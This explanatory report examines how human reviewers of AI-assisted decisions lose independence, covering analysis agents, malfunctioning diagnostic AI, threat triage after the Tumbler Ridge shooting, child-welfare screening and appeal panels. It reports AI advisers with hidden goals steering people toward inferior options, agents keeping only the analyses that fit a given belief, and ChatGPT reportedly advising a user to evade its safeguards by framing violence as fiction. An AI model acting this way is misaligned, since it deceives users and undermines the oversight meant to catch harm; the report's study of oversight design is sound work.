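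In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61 per cent of the time. This suggests that the participants did not keep control of the recommendation. A manager who reviews only the final recommendation may find that it follows reasonably from earlier choices that nobody examined.

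Little of this was apparent from the participants' own accounts. Afterwards they could mostly recall what they had chosen, and just over half felt that the final recommendation belonged more to them than to the agent. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

### How much the result proves

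The coin flips make the main effect hard to dispute, but the setting favoured the agent, which was instructed to take a side. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and an experienced agronomist might have been harder to persuade. KIberblick notes other limitations: the study used only one task, with synthetic data; nearly a third of participants had at most two years' experience in analysis; and the researchers registered their plan after the first 17 people had started.

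Following the agent also wasn't necessarily a mistake, because both options were defensible and someone who sees little difference between them loses little by taking a suggestion. The agent also seems to have improved the work in other ways. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55 per cent of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation that removed the agent to protect its analysts' independence might get many more bad analyses.

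A signature on the report no longer shows that a second person considered the choices. Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch won't reveal when this hasn't happened either, because there was no error to catch.

凤凰网 also reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. However, in a study of 20 professionals, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that experts more often broke a data-science test down and scrutinised what the agent produced. Participants who delegated more of the test completed more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The two findings are compatible because an expert can recognise a flawed analysis without knowing which of two sound analyses she would have preferred on her own.

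People can fail to notice influence even when the advice is bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options in everyday financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Two of the advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, and they multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight. Yet in the financial decisions, 87 per cent of people called one of these advisers helpful and 79 per cent said the same of the other, compared with 97.5 per cent for a neutral adviser. A reviewer's satisfaction with the software is therefore poor evidence that it has not influenced her judgement.

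### Judging before seeing the output

One way to keep reviewers' judgement independent is to have them record a verdict before they see the system's. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, meaning a step that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer.

In a recent trial, doctors failed to keep their judgement independent of an AI system. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify heart sounds with an AI system that gradually malfunctioned. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the AI's reliability fell from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, then zero, and the doctors' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. Neely also reports that only 12.5 per cent of the doctors volunteered that the system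 had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly.

The doctors were not simply copying the AI, or they would have beaten their own 81 per cent at the start and got everything wrong at the end. But the AI still seems to have led them into errors. Schlicker and colleagues found that the doctors' performance declined as the AI became less reliable, even where they were more accurate than the AI and even when they had to classify the case themselves first. In the last block, doctors who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65 per cent of the time. With so few doctors, that gap could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that judging first helped.

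Having people judge before they see the system's advice has worked better elsewhere. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had people judge defendants in two simulated experiments. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system made people less accurate, particularly when they received it before giving their own judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested several kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 people, including one in which people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion. With the cognitive forcing designs taken together, people accepted wrong suggestions less often than when they were shown a suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they liked these designs less.

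In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues found that those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the broader risk that clinicians may reject correct AI output that conflicts with their first impression and accept wrong output that fits it. If judging first just makes reviewers more stubborn, they will catch more of the system's errors but also override more of its correct decisions, which is a poor trade-off when the system is usually right.

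Stubbornness can't explain the heart-sound result, because the AI was always wrong in the last block and stubborn doctors should have done better there. A more likely explanation is that the doctors' first judgements were weak. Classifying a heart sound takes a trained ear, and 38 per cent of the doctors were still in training. Their self-confidence also fell faster than their trust in the AI, so some may have assumed they had misheard when the AI disagreed. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sound and the visual cues, which may have made first judgements less reliable as well as making the cases harder. Someone weighing written evidence about a defendant may be able to form a more reliable first judgement. No study has varied these factors separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

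For the housing panel, judging each case before seeing the software's verdict is still worth trying, partly because it leaves a record. Suppose that over a year of 150 cases, the panel's first verdict differs from the software's in 40, and the panel switches to the software's verdict in 30 of those. The record lets the city identify those 30 cases, which would otherwise look like ordinary agreement, and investigate the facts. If the panel was right at first in 20 of them, the software is leading it to abandon good decisions. If it was right at first in five, the software is mostly helping.

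### The original evidence and the question

A reviewer who sees only a summary can't tell what it omits, so reviewers need access to the source material. But the heart-sound trial shows that access alone can achieve little, since the doctors could hear the recordings. Herdağdelen's analysts also had the data and could have run any analysis they liked.

Reviewers' access to discarded work matters more as agents do more of the selecting. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that AI agents given the same data but opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions, in tests across four fields including public health and political science. After trying different analyses, the agents tended to choose final ones that fitted the belief they had been given. Someone who read only the final analysis could find every step defensible and never learn about the analyses the agent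 had dropped.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two agents that immigration reduces support for social policy, and the agents' average estimates barely moved. The effect may depend partly on how much freedom an agent has. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes a medical experiment in which labels for an exposure, such as "vaccine" or "alcohol", influenced an agent's analysis of the same evidence. The results differed less between labels when the prompt stated exactly which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure.

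Before the software opens any file, the city's policy staff could decide how many nights a week count as living at an address and who has to prove it. The software would then no longer make those two choices, and the council can debate them in public.

The panel also needs a way to find page 61. If it read ten of the 68 omitted pages at random, it would have only about a 15 per cent chance of finding the neighbour's letter. An index with one line for each document would be better. Better still, the city could ask the tenant which documents matter most, since she knows what is in them and has good reason to point them out.

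### Both sides of the argument

Herdağdelen and colleagues write that their agent influenced people by "making the case for only one option". It didn't lie to anyone. They suggest that agents could give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view first. Both ideas are sensible, but the trial didn't test them.

The housing software could print the strongest argument for cutting the benefit beside the strongest argument for keeping it, in random order. Both arguments would still rest on the same 12 pages. In a clear case, presenting both sides will also make the weaker one look better than it should, which could increase false overrides. The two-sided format therefore suits cases where the right decision is unclear, and the panel should be free to say that one side's argument was weak.

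An explanation of the system's recommendation usually supports the conclusion the system has already reached. Experts do want explanations. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with psychologists and computer scientists who checked AI-graded tests, and insight into the AI's decision process was one of the main requests. But explanations don't necessarily protect reviewers from the system's errors. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately biased an AI tool and asked hundreds of clinicians to diagnose acute breathing problems with it. The tool cut their accuracy by eleven points, despite its explanations.

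Explanations probably help most when they give the reviewer something to check. The panel can check "Water use at this address has doubled since March" against meter readings, but "High probability of a second resident" gives it no specific evidence to look at.

### Reasons for agreeing

Many organisations ask reviewers to give reasons only when they override the system. This makes agreeing quicker than overriding and leaves no record of why reviewers agreed. Asking for reasons in both cases removes the difference in effort.

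The reasons a reviewer gives may not be their own. Most of Herdağdelen's participants could justify their choices fluently, using the agent's arguments. In an older experiment described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the estate agents denied it and credited their professional judgement.

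Reviewers who are asked "Why do you agree?" on a form will write many plausible paragraphs. It would be more revealing to ask them for one fact from the original file that is not in the summary, and for the finding that would have changed their minds. A panel member who has read only the summary can't supply that fact. Answering these questions takes perhaps ten minutes, which is feasible for a panel that reviews three cases a week but not for the payment clerk.

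### A second reader

In March 2004, after bombs killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid, the FBI ran a partial fingerprint from the investigation through its computer database. The search returned 20 candidates. An examiner matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed, but all four were wrong. Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, and Mayfield went free after two weeks in custody.

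The US Justice Department's inspector general, in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), pointed to the unusual similarity of the two fingerprints. A search through millions of records is good at finding near matches, so the computer had selected a candidate likely to fool an expert. The FBI's verifying examiner also knew that a colleague had declared a match.

That knowledge can strongly affect a reviewer's judgement. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, and told them it was the pair wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Only one stood by the match. The sample was tiny and the story was unusually powerful, but the other four changed their own expert judgements of the same evidence.

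Hiding the first verdict would have solved only part of the problem in Mayfield's case, because a second examiner would still have received the near match the computer picked. It would be a stronger check to give her the crime-scene print with several similar candidates, without telling her which one her colleague chose. For the housing panel, the equivalent is a second reader who gets the full file without the summary, the recommendation or the first reader's notes.

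When a reviewer has to see the earlier verdict, as on an appeal, being told whether a person or an AI produced it can affect her judgement. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, and told some that a person had produced the score and others that an AI had. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, reports that the "fairness gap", the study's measure of how far off the experts' revised marks were, was 22 per cent larger when the score was labelled as an AI's. Where the law allows, it may help to withhold the source until the reviewer has decided.

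### Three approvals of one analysis

Organisations often respond to a serious error by adding another signature. How much this helps depends on what the signatories read.

If each reviewer catches half of 100 wrong recommendations, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently, one reviewer misses 50, two together miss about 25, and three together miss about 12. But if they all read the same summary, and in 40 of the cases it omits the fact that would expose the error, none of them can catch those 40. Each reviewer may still catch 50 errors, by finding five in six of the other 60, but adding reviewers can't reduce the number missed below 40.

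| Reviewers | Errors missed if reviewers are independent | Errors missed if all read the same summary |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | about 42 |
| 3 | 12.5 | about 40 |

In the right-hand column, a third reviewer catches between one and two more errors, and no number of additional reviewers would bring the number missed below 40. Two independent reviewers do better than any number who share the summary. An auditor who saw that each reviewer missed 50 per cent of errors, and multiplied those rates together, would believe that three reviewers missed 12 or 13 errors when they actually missed about 40.

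Reviewers can also share a source that is less visible than a summary. Courts designed their rules to stop experts from favouring the client who pays them, but Balisagar (2026), in *The Damages Expert's New Blind Spot?*, worries that valuation experts on opposite sides of a lawsuit may now both be swayed by the same AI system. Herdağdelen's study suggests how a system could sway both sides the same way without any hidden instruction. According to KIberblick, an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Two teams with good analysts could use that agent separately, reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation.

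Human analysts who work separately on the same data often disagree, and a decision-maker can at least tell from the disagreement that the answer depends on judgement calls. If the analysts all start from one agent's defaults, the decision-maker loses that evidence.

Keeping reviewers apart all week to preserve their independence would also make a dull job lonelier. In both of Faas and colleagues' studies, people who checked AI output wanted contact with other reviewers, and the university tutors in the later study valued a feature for sharing their work with each other. The housing panel needs to separate its members only until each has written down a verdict. One of them can read the full file without the software's summary, which might take an extra hour per case, while the others start from the summary and the tenant's own list of documents. Then they can meet, open the software's recommendation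 and discuss page 61.

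## Triage of ambiguous incidents

The housing panel can leave a hard case until Thursday, but some alerts need a decision within the hour. Suppose the city has a chat assistant that answers tenants' questions about benefits. At 4.40 on a Friday afternoon, its software flags a message from a tenant: "Stop my money again and I'll burn that office down. I know when you all leave." Fifteen people are still working there, and nobody knows whether he means it.

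### From alert to decision

The routing rule sends every threat to a person, whatever the software's confidence level, so the alert goes to a duty officer. She records the time, the exact words and the software's only input, which was this message. She also sets a deadline based on the possible harm. Staff leave at 5.30, so someone has to decide by 5.15.

She then looks for evidence the detector did not use. The tenant's file shows that the city stopped his benefit that morning for the second time this year, and that the first stop was a mistake. The receptionist remembers him as loud but never violent. The officer phones him and gets no answer.

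Before settling on an explanation, the reviewer lists the alternatives. The account holder may be venting, he may mean the threat, or someone else may be using his account. The alert has already labelled the message a threat, and people will read the rest of the file that way unless the alternatives are written down too. For each explanation, she asks what else she would expect to find. If someone else wrote the message, it may have come from an unfamiliar device, which takes two minutes to check. The stopped benefit explains why he is angry, but it doesn't help her tell whether he means the threat, because it would be in his file either way.

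She rates severity and reversibility separately from likelihood, for both the threat and the city's response. A fire in an occupied building could kill people. A police visit to a frightened man's flat can also go badly, and a record of it may affect him for years. An apology will usually repair the damage from an unnecessary phone call.

The officer recommends a response and a named manager decides. If the manager doesn't answer by 5.10, a named deputy decides, and if neither answers, a guard stands at the door. Without this default, nothing would be done if neither answered.

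Before the manager gives an opinion, everyone involved writes down a probability and a preferred response. If the receptionist wants to call the police and the manager doesn't, the manager has to write a sentence explaining why. This takes a minute or two, and nobody has to reconstruct the disagreement from memory if there is later a fire.

The officer also schedules checks for one month and six months later to find out what happened. The city should follow up on the alerts it dismissed as well as those it acted on, because only the dismissed ones can show how often threats like his are carried out when nobody intervenes.

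### How likely is likely enough

Let *p* be the probability that harm will follow if the city does nothing. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm, meaning a response to a danger that wasn't there, and C_miss the cost of a miss. Suppose for now that acting always prevents the harm. Acting then costs (1 − *p*) × C_false on average, and doing nothing costs *p* × C_miss. The city should act when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

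which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed fire is nine times as bad as a needless police visit, the city should call the police when the probability of a fire exceeds 10 per cent. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 3 per cent chance that a man will set a fire. A manager who accepts the second ratio would call the police immediately, but one who accepts the first would not. They disagree about how bad a missed fire is compared with a needless visit, so spending another hour on the man's file may not settle the disagreement.

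Few responses prevent all of the harm. If a response prevents a share *s* of it, the threshold becomes

*p* > C_false / (C_false + *s* × C_miss)

Each response therefore has its own threshold. In the table, all the figures are invented, and a missed fire costs 1,000 units.

| Response | Cost if there was no danger | Share of harm prevented | Better than nothing above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phone him and restore the payment during a check | 1 | 30% | 0.3% |
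| Put a guard on the door | 10 | 50% | 2.0% |
| Ask the police to visit him | 100 | 80% | 11.1% |

At 3 per cent, the phone call and the guard are each better than doing nothing, but the police visit is not. The responses also prevent some of the same harm. If the call and the restored payment have already removed 30 per cent of the expected harm, a guard can prevent less, and the threshold for adding one rises to about 2.8 per cent.

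People are bad at telling a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent chance, so nobody should treat these results as precise. Often they don't need to be. If the threshold for acting is 0.1 per cent and everyone's estimate falls between 1 and 5 per cent, the city should act without first settling the exact figure.

### What "imminent and credible" implies

Organisations that handle threats seldom write down a probability. They tend to use a verbal standard, such as "imminent and credible", which has real advantages. Users can read it in advance, and it gives staff some protection against acting on a hunch. But reviewers who apply it still act at some level of probability, and that level implies a ratio of costs:

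C_miss / C_false = (1 − *p*) / *p*

If reviewers take "credible" to mean more likely than not, they are treating a needless call to the police and a missed killing as equally bad. If they call the police once the probability reaches 10 per cent, they are treating the missed killing as nine times as bad, and at 1 per cent, 99 times. Hardly anyone would defend treating the two as equally bad if asked. But "credible" doesn't specify a probability, so the question may never come up, and two reviewers can apply the same word with very different ratios.

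"Imminent" adds a condition about time. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of killing people in the next year may not look imminently dangerous on any particular day. Waiting until the danger is closer makes sense only if someone will still be watching then.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had reviewed and banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

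O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the outline in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police released the attacker's name, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

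The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, says the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the posts. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

In the lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Complaints from September add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified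 it. This claim is made "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him, and political and public relations concerns play no part. The statements Bond quotes do not address whether some investigators wanted to call the police. Altman has apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police.

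### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote in the letter that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and that reviewers can now refer a user even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated systems. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

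O'Leary says OpenAI began working with experts on its criteria "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If so, the company may have had a looser standard in place while a case that met it remained closed. She does not say whether anyone reviewed the closed cases again. An organisation that lowers its threshold should reopen the cases that fell just short of the old one, starting with the most severe.

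OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's current procedure. Software flags an account, and trained staff read the flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and patterns over time. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user, or refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. The company notifies police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This covers most of a triage procedure, but OpenAI doesn't state who makes the final decision, how quickly, or whether anyone records a disagreement.

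OpenAI has since added milder responses. Under changes announced in October, ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and the company may temporarily pause accounts after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These steps do little harm to an innocent user, so OpenAI can use them even when a real threat is unlikely. But they don't alert anyone who could intervene in person.

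### The lawsuits so far

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. In September, 30 people who were at the school, including students and teachers, filed suits, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then sued as well (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 22 September 2026).

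OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' suits. It argues that courts in British Columbia should hear them because the witnesses and records are there and the cases depend on local law, policing and mental health care (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

On 3 December, over OpenAI's objections, the judge ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that passages about making weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. The logs should give outsiders a much better idea of what the reviewers could have seen, though they won't show who decided what at OpenAI. The court has not ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent.

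### Judging the decision without its outcome

Anyone who reads those logs will know that a shooting followed, so a violent scenario typed eight months earlier will look like a plan. In June 2025 it could also have been fiction, a morbid fantasy or a cry for help. The Canadian Press recounts a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If that is right, a label of "fiction" on such a conversation was weak evidence that the user was harmless.

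Other signs came from outside ChatGPT. The Decoder mentions that she allegedly simulated a shopping mall shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. Investigators could consider that alongside her chats once they had her name, but OpenAI's reviewers had no obvious way to see it.

O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today has the same weakness, because the people applying the new criteria know what happened. A better test would mix old cases with known outcomes into a batch of similar ones, change the identifying details, and give them to assessors who don't know which is which. Their referral rate for the harmless accounts would be as informative as their rate for the dangerous ones.

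OpenAI has not published how many similar accounts it banned whose users did not go on to attack anyone, and whether its decision was right depends heavily on that number. Suppose it banned 50 comparable users in a year and one went on to kill, so the chance for each was 2 per cent. If a police referral prevents half of such attacks, referring all 50 makes sense as long as an attack is more than 98 times as bad as a needless referral. If there were 2,000 comparable users, the chance was 0.05 per cent and an attack would have to be more than about 4,000 times as bad.

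A referral can lead to much worse than a ten-minute conversation with a police officer. If that were all a needless referral involved, many people would accept even that second ratio. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian farmer who was arrested after a referral and accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag. OpenAI cites the case as evidence that referrals work, and the referral may have saved the boy's life. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If 1,999 harmless people were each held for 54 days, they would spend almost 300 years in custody in total.

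Most referrals won't end in custody, but OpenAI doesn't control what the police do next, so it can't determine C_false on its own. OpenAI can influence C_false by sending the police the whole conversation, stating how likely it thinks an attack is, and listing what it couldn't check.

Police referrals can also harm users who are never referred. A person troubled by violent thoughts may stop talking about them, to a chatbot or anyone else, if the conversation could bring the police. No one has measured this effect, but with hundreds of millions of users, even a small one could matter. OpenAI already volunteers information about violence more often than governments make emergency requests. It made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, while OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of the year.

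Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure to compare with the 200 and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The number therefore can't show whether the threshold is now too high or too low. The company plans a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to particular measures.

### Reviewers, criterion or chain of command

The reviewers seem the least likely weak point in the June 2025 decision. The software raised the alert, people read it, and the Journal reports that some of them were alarmed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with disturbing messages. A shortage of reviewers could easily explain a missed account in other cases, but about a dozen people reportedly discussed this one.

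The referral criterion better explains why the account wasn't referred. OpenAI's letter says the same account would now lead to a referral, so by its account the old criteria made the difference. The general standard has barely changed, since a spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral in June 2025 required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", which is close to OpenAI's current wording. But reviewers now apply it differently and can refer a user who hasn't discussed a target, means and timing. O'Leary's remark that staff found no "credible and imminent planning" suggests that they may have been looking for a plan, although a user can be dangerous without writing one in the chat.

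The criterion also fitted badly with the ban. A ban stops one account from using ChatGPT, but it does little about a user's access to guns, and the company can no longer see what she writes. OpenAI decided that the danger was not imminent, removed its best means of noticing if that changed, and then failed to recognise her when she came back. Keeping a dangerous user's account open to monitor it would raise other problems. A follow-up by someone outside the company would have avoided both those problems and the loss of monitoring. OpenAI did not introduce parental controls, which can alert a parent to signs of acute distress, until the autumn of 2025, and they work only when the parent and teenager have linked their accounts.

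If the plaintiffs are right, however, investigators judged the threat credible and someone above them overruled them. A better criterion might then have changed nothing, since that person could have overruled them again. A dated record of each person's recommendation, and of who made the final decision, would settle much of the dispute. If OpenAI kept one, the lawsuits may reveal it.

Letting any one employee call the police would risk too many needless referrals. If 12 people discuss a harmless account and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to refer it, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one will want to. Requiring two to agree cuts that to 12 per cent, though the true figures would differ because real colleagues influence each other. A better rule would let two trained assessors make a referral, and let only a named person outside public relations block it, in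 writing and within a day. This would reduce the risk that one alarmist employee refers a harmless account or that a nervous executive blocks a justified referral.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the deeper problem is leaving these companies to regulate themselves when they could be required to report violent threats. One reason to take this argument seriously is that the public should decide how many needless police visits to accept to prevent one massacre, and a company that fears lawsuits and bad publicity has its own reasons to prefer one answer. But a legal duty to report could also make things worse if companies protected themselves by reporting everything.

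A referral in June 2025 might not have prevented the attack. The RCMP would have received a report eight months before the attack about violent writing with no stated target or date, and it is unknown what they would have done with it.

### Screening calls about children

Child-protection hotlines have made similar decisions for decades. The US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that agencies received about 4.3 million reports of possible abuse or neglect in 2022 and took up roughly half. About 3.1 million children received an investigation or a similar response, and agencies identified about 559,000 of them, or 18 per cent, as victims. If agencies take up the likeliest reports first, the weakest reports they accept must have less than an 18 per cent chance of being confirmed. By the formula above, agencies are treating a miss as at least four or five times as bad as a needless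 investigation. This estimate is crude because investigators fail to confirm some real abuse, but people who disagree with the ratio can use the published figures to challenge it.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare call screeners have used a risk score since 2016. It runs from 1 to 20 and uses county records to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The screener also hears the caller's allegation, which the score leaves out. The county investigates the highest-scoring cases by default, and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to. At OpenAI, by contrast, the employees who wanted action had to persuade their managers, according to the Journal.

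De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that when a software fault made the tool display wrong scores, screeners were less likely to follow its recommendation, even if an override needed a supervisor's approval. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that with the screeners' decisions, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points. They estimated that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 points. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the screeners' decisions were more accurate, and the study's results on accuracy were more mixed.

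The county can check its system against the outcomes of thousands of calls a year, although the removal of a child is an imperfect measure of danger because it is partly the agency's own doing. A company looking for mass killers can't do the same, because attacks like the one in Tumbler Ridge are too rare. If the police agreed to report back, the company could still track more common events, such as whether police found a weapon or whether a user it decided not to refer was later arrested for violence.

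## Ruling on individual people: evidence, reasons and the law

An officer who triages a threat guesses what someone will do next, while the housing panel must decide what a tenant is owed, and the tenant can argue the case in person.

Suppose a supervisor checks only the software's output. A tenant's file lists her brother at her address, and the rule cuts her benefit when a second adult lives there. The software did the sum correctly, so the supervisor approves the cut. Although the check was careful, the tenant may still be losing money she is entitled to, because the file may be wrong or the rule may not fit her case.

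### What a hearing can change

At a hearing, the tenant can tell the panel that her brother rents a room in another town, and the panel can ask for his rent receipts. If he sleeps at her flat three nights a week, the panel has to decide what "living at" an address means, which the rule may not define. If he moved in for two months to nurse her after an operation, the rule clearly applies, but the panel might think it unfair to penalise her and could make an exception if the council has given it that power.

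The panel can also give reasons. If it tells the tenant, "Your brother spends three nights a week with you, and we count anyone who spends two or more as a resident," she can dispute the number of nights or the threshold. She would have to guess what went wrong if she were told only that the city had reviewed the decision and upheld it.

Hearings also allow irrelevant factors to affect decisions. A confident tenant with a lawyer will probably do better than a frightened one with the same facts. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm made worse decisions than it would have, although they rarely questioned anyone for long. The panel can reduce this risk by asking for documents wherever they exist, accepting evidence by phone or in writing, and offering every tenant an adviser.

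### Setting up the ruling

The city first has to decide who may refer a case. Some tenants won't understand the letter they receive, so front-line staff and advice charities should be able to refer cases too. The city also has to decide whether the benefit continues during the review, because a tenant who wins after three months without it may already have lost her home.

The panel can hold a full rehearing, in which it makes its own findings and gives the earlier decision no special weight, or a limited review, in which it asks only whether the earlier decision was reasonable. Limited review makes sense when someone has already heard the witnesses, but it makes little sense when software made the first decision, because nobody has yet listened to the tenant. The panel can save time by rehearing only the facts she disputes.

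A panel costs more than a single decider and can be more or less accurate. If three members each have a 70 per cent chance of getting a disputed fact right, and err independently, the majority will be right 78 per cent of the time. But if each has a 40 per cent chance, perhaps because a forged document is convincing, the majority will be right 35 per cent of the time. A sensible compromise is to give simple factual disputes to one person, who can pass a case to the panel if it depends on what the rule means.

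The time allowed includes both the hours per case and the deadline for a ruling. Reading an 80-page file, hearing the tenant and writing the decision could easily take three hours. If the city allows only one hour, the panel will probably skimp on the reading or the reasons. There also needs to be a consequence for missing the deadline. For example, the city could restore the payment automatically if the panel hasn't ruled within six weeks.

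The panel's duty to give reasons should cover the facts it found, any evidence it rejected and how it interpreted the rule. Someone outside the panel should be able to hear an appeal against its decision. Writing reasons also helps the panel, because a member who can't explain why she disbelieved a witness may reconsider.

Finally, the city has to decide whether a ruling applies to other cases. Suppose the panel decides that weekend visitors are not residents, and the software has cut 400 other benefits on the same ground. If the ruling affects only one file, those 400 people remain underpaid until they appeal. The city could instead change the software and reopen their cases. A bad ruling would then affect all of them too, so someone should approve the change and check a few of the reopened files first.

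### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to put a small deliberative body above a huge automated system. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced it in 2018 to review decisions about users' posts. Users can appeal to the Board and Meta can refer cases, and the Board chooses which ones to hear. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, including eight referrals from Meta, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals.

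The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of decision. In 2024, the Board issued 32 standard decisions, which are in-depth reviews with recommendations, and two expedited decisions, which deal quickly with urgent cases. It also issued 31 summary decisions, which it uses when Meta reverses its original decision after learning that the Board has selected the case.

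The annual report gives no overturn rate, but the summary decisions show that Meta abandoned its original position in nearly half of the 65. A second look by someone at Meta was apparently enough to correct many of these mistakes. The Oversight Board doesn't choose cases at random, so we can't use this figure to estimate how often Meta is wrong in general. The Board also overturns decisions to leave posts up. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, for instance, it ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a local politician that contained hate speech against refugees.

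Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post. It can decline the Board's recommendations about its rules and systems, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

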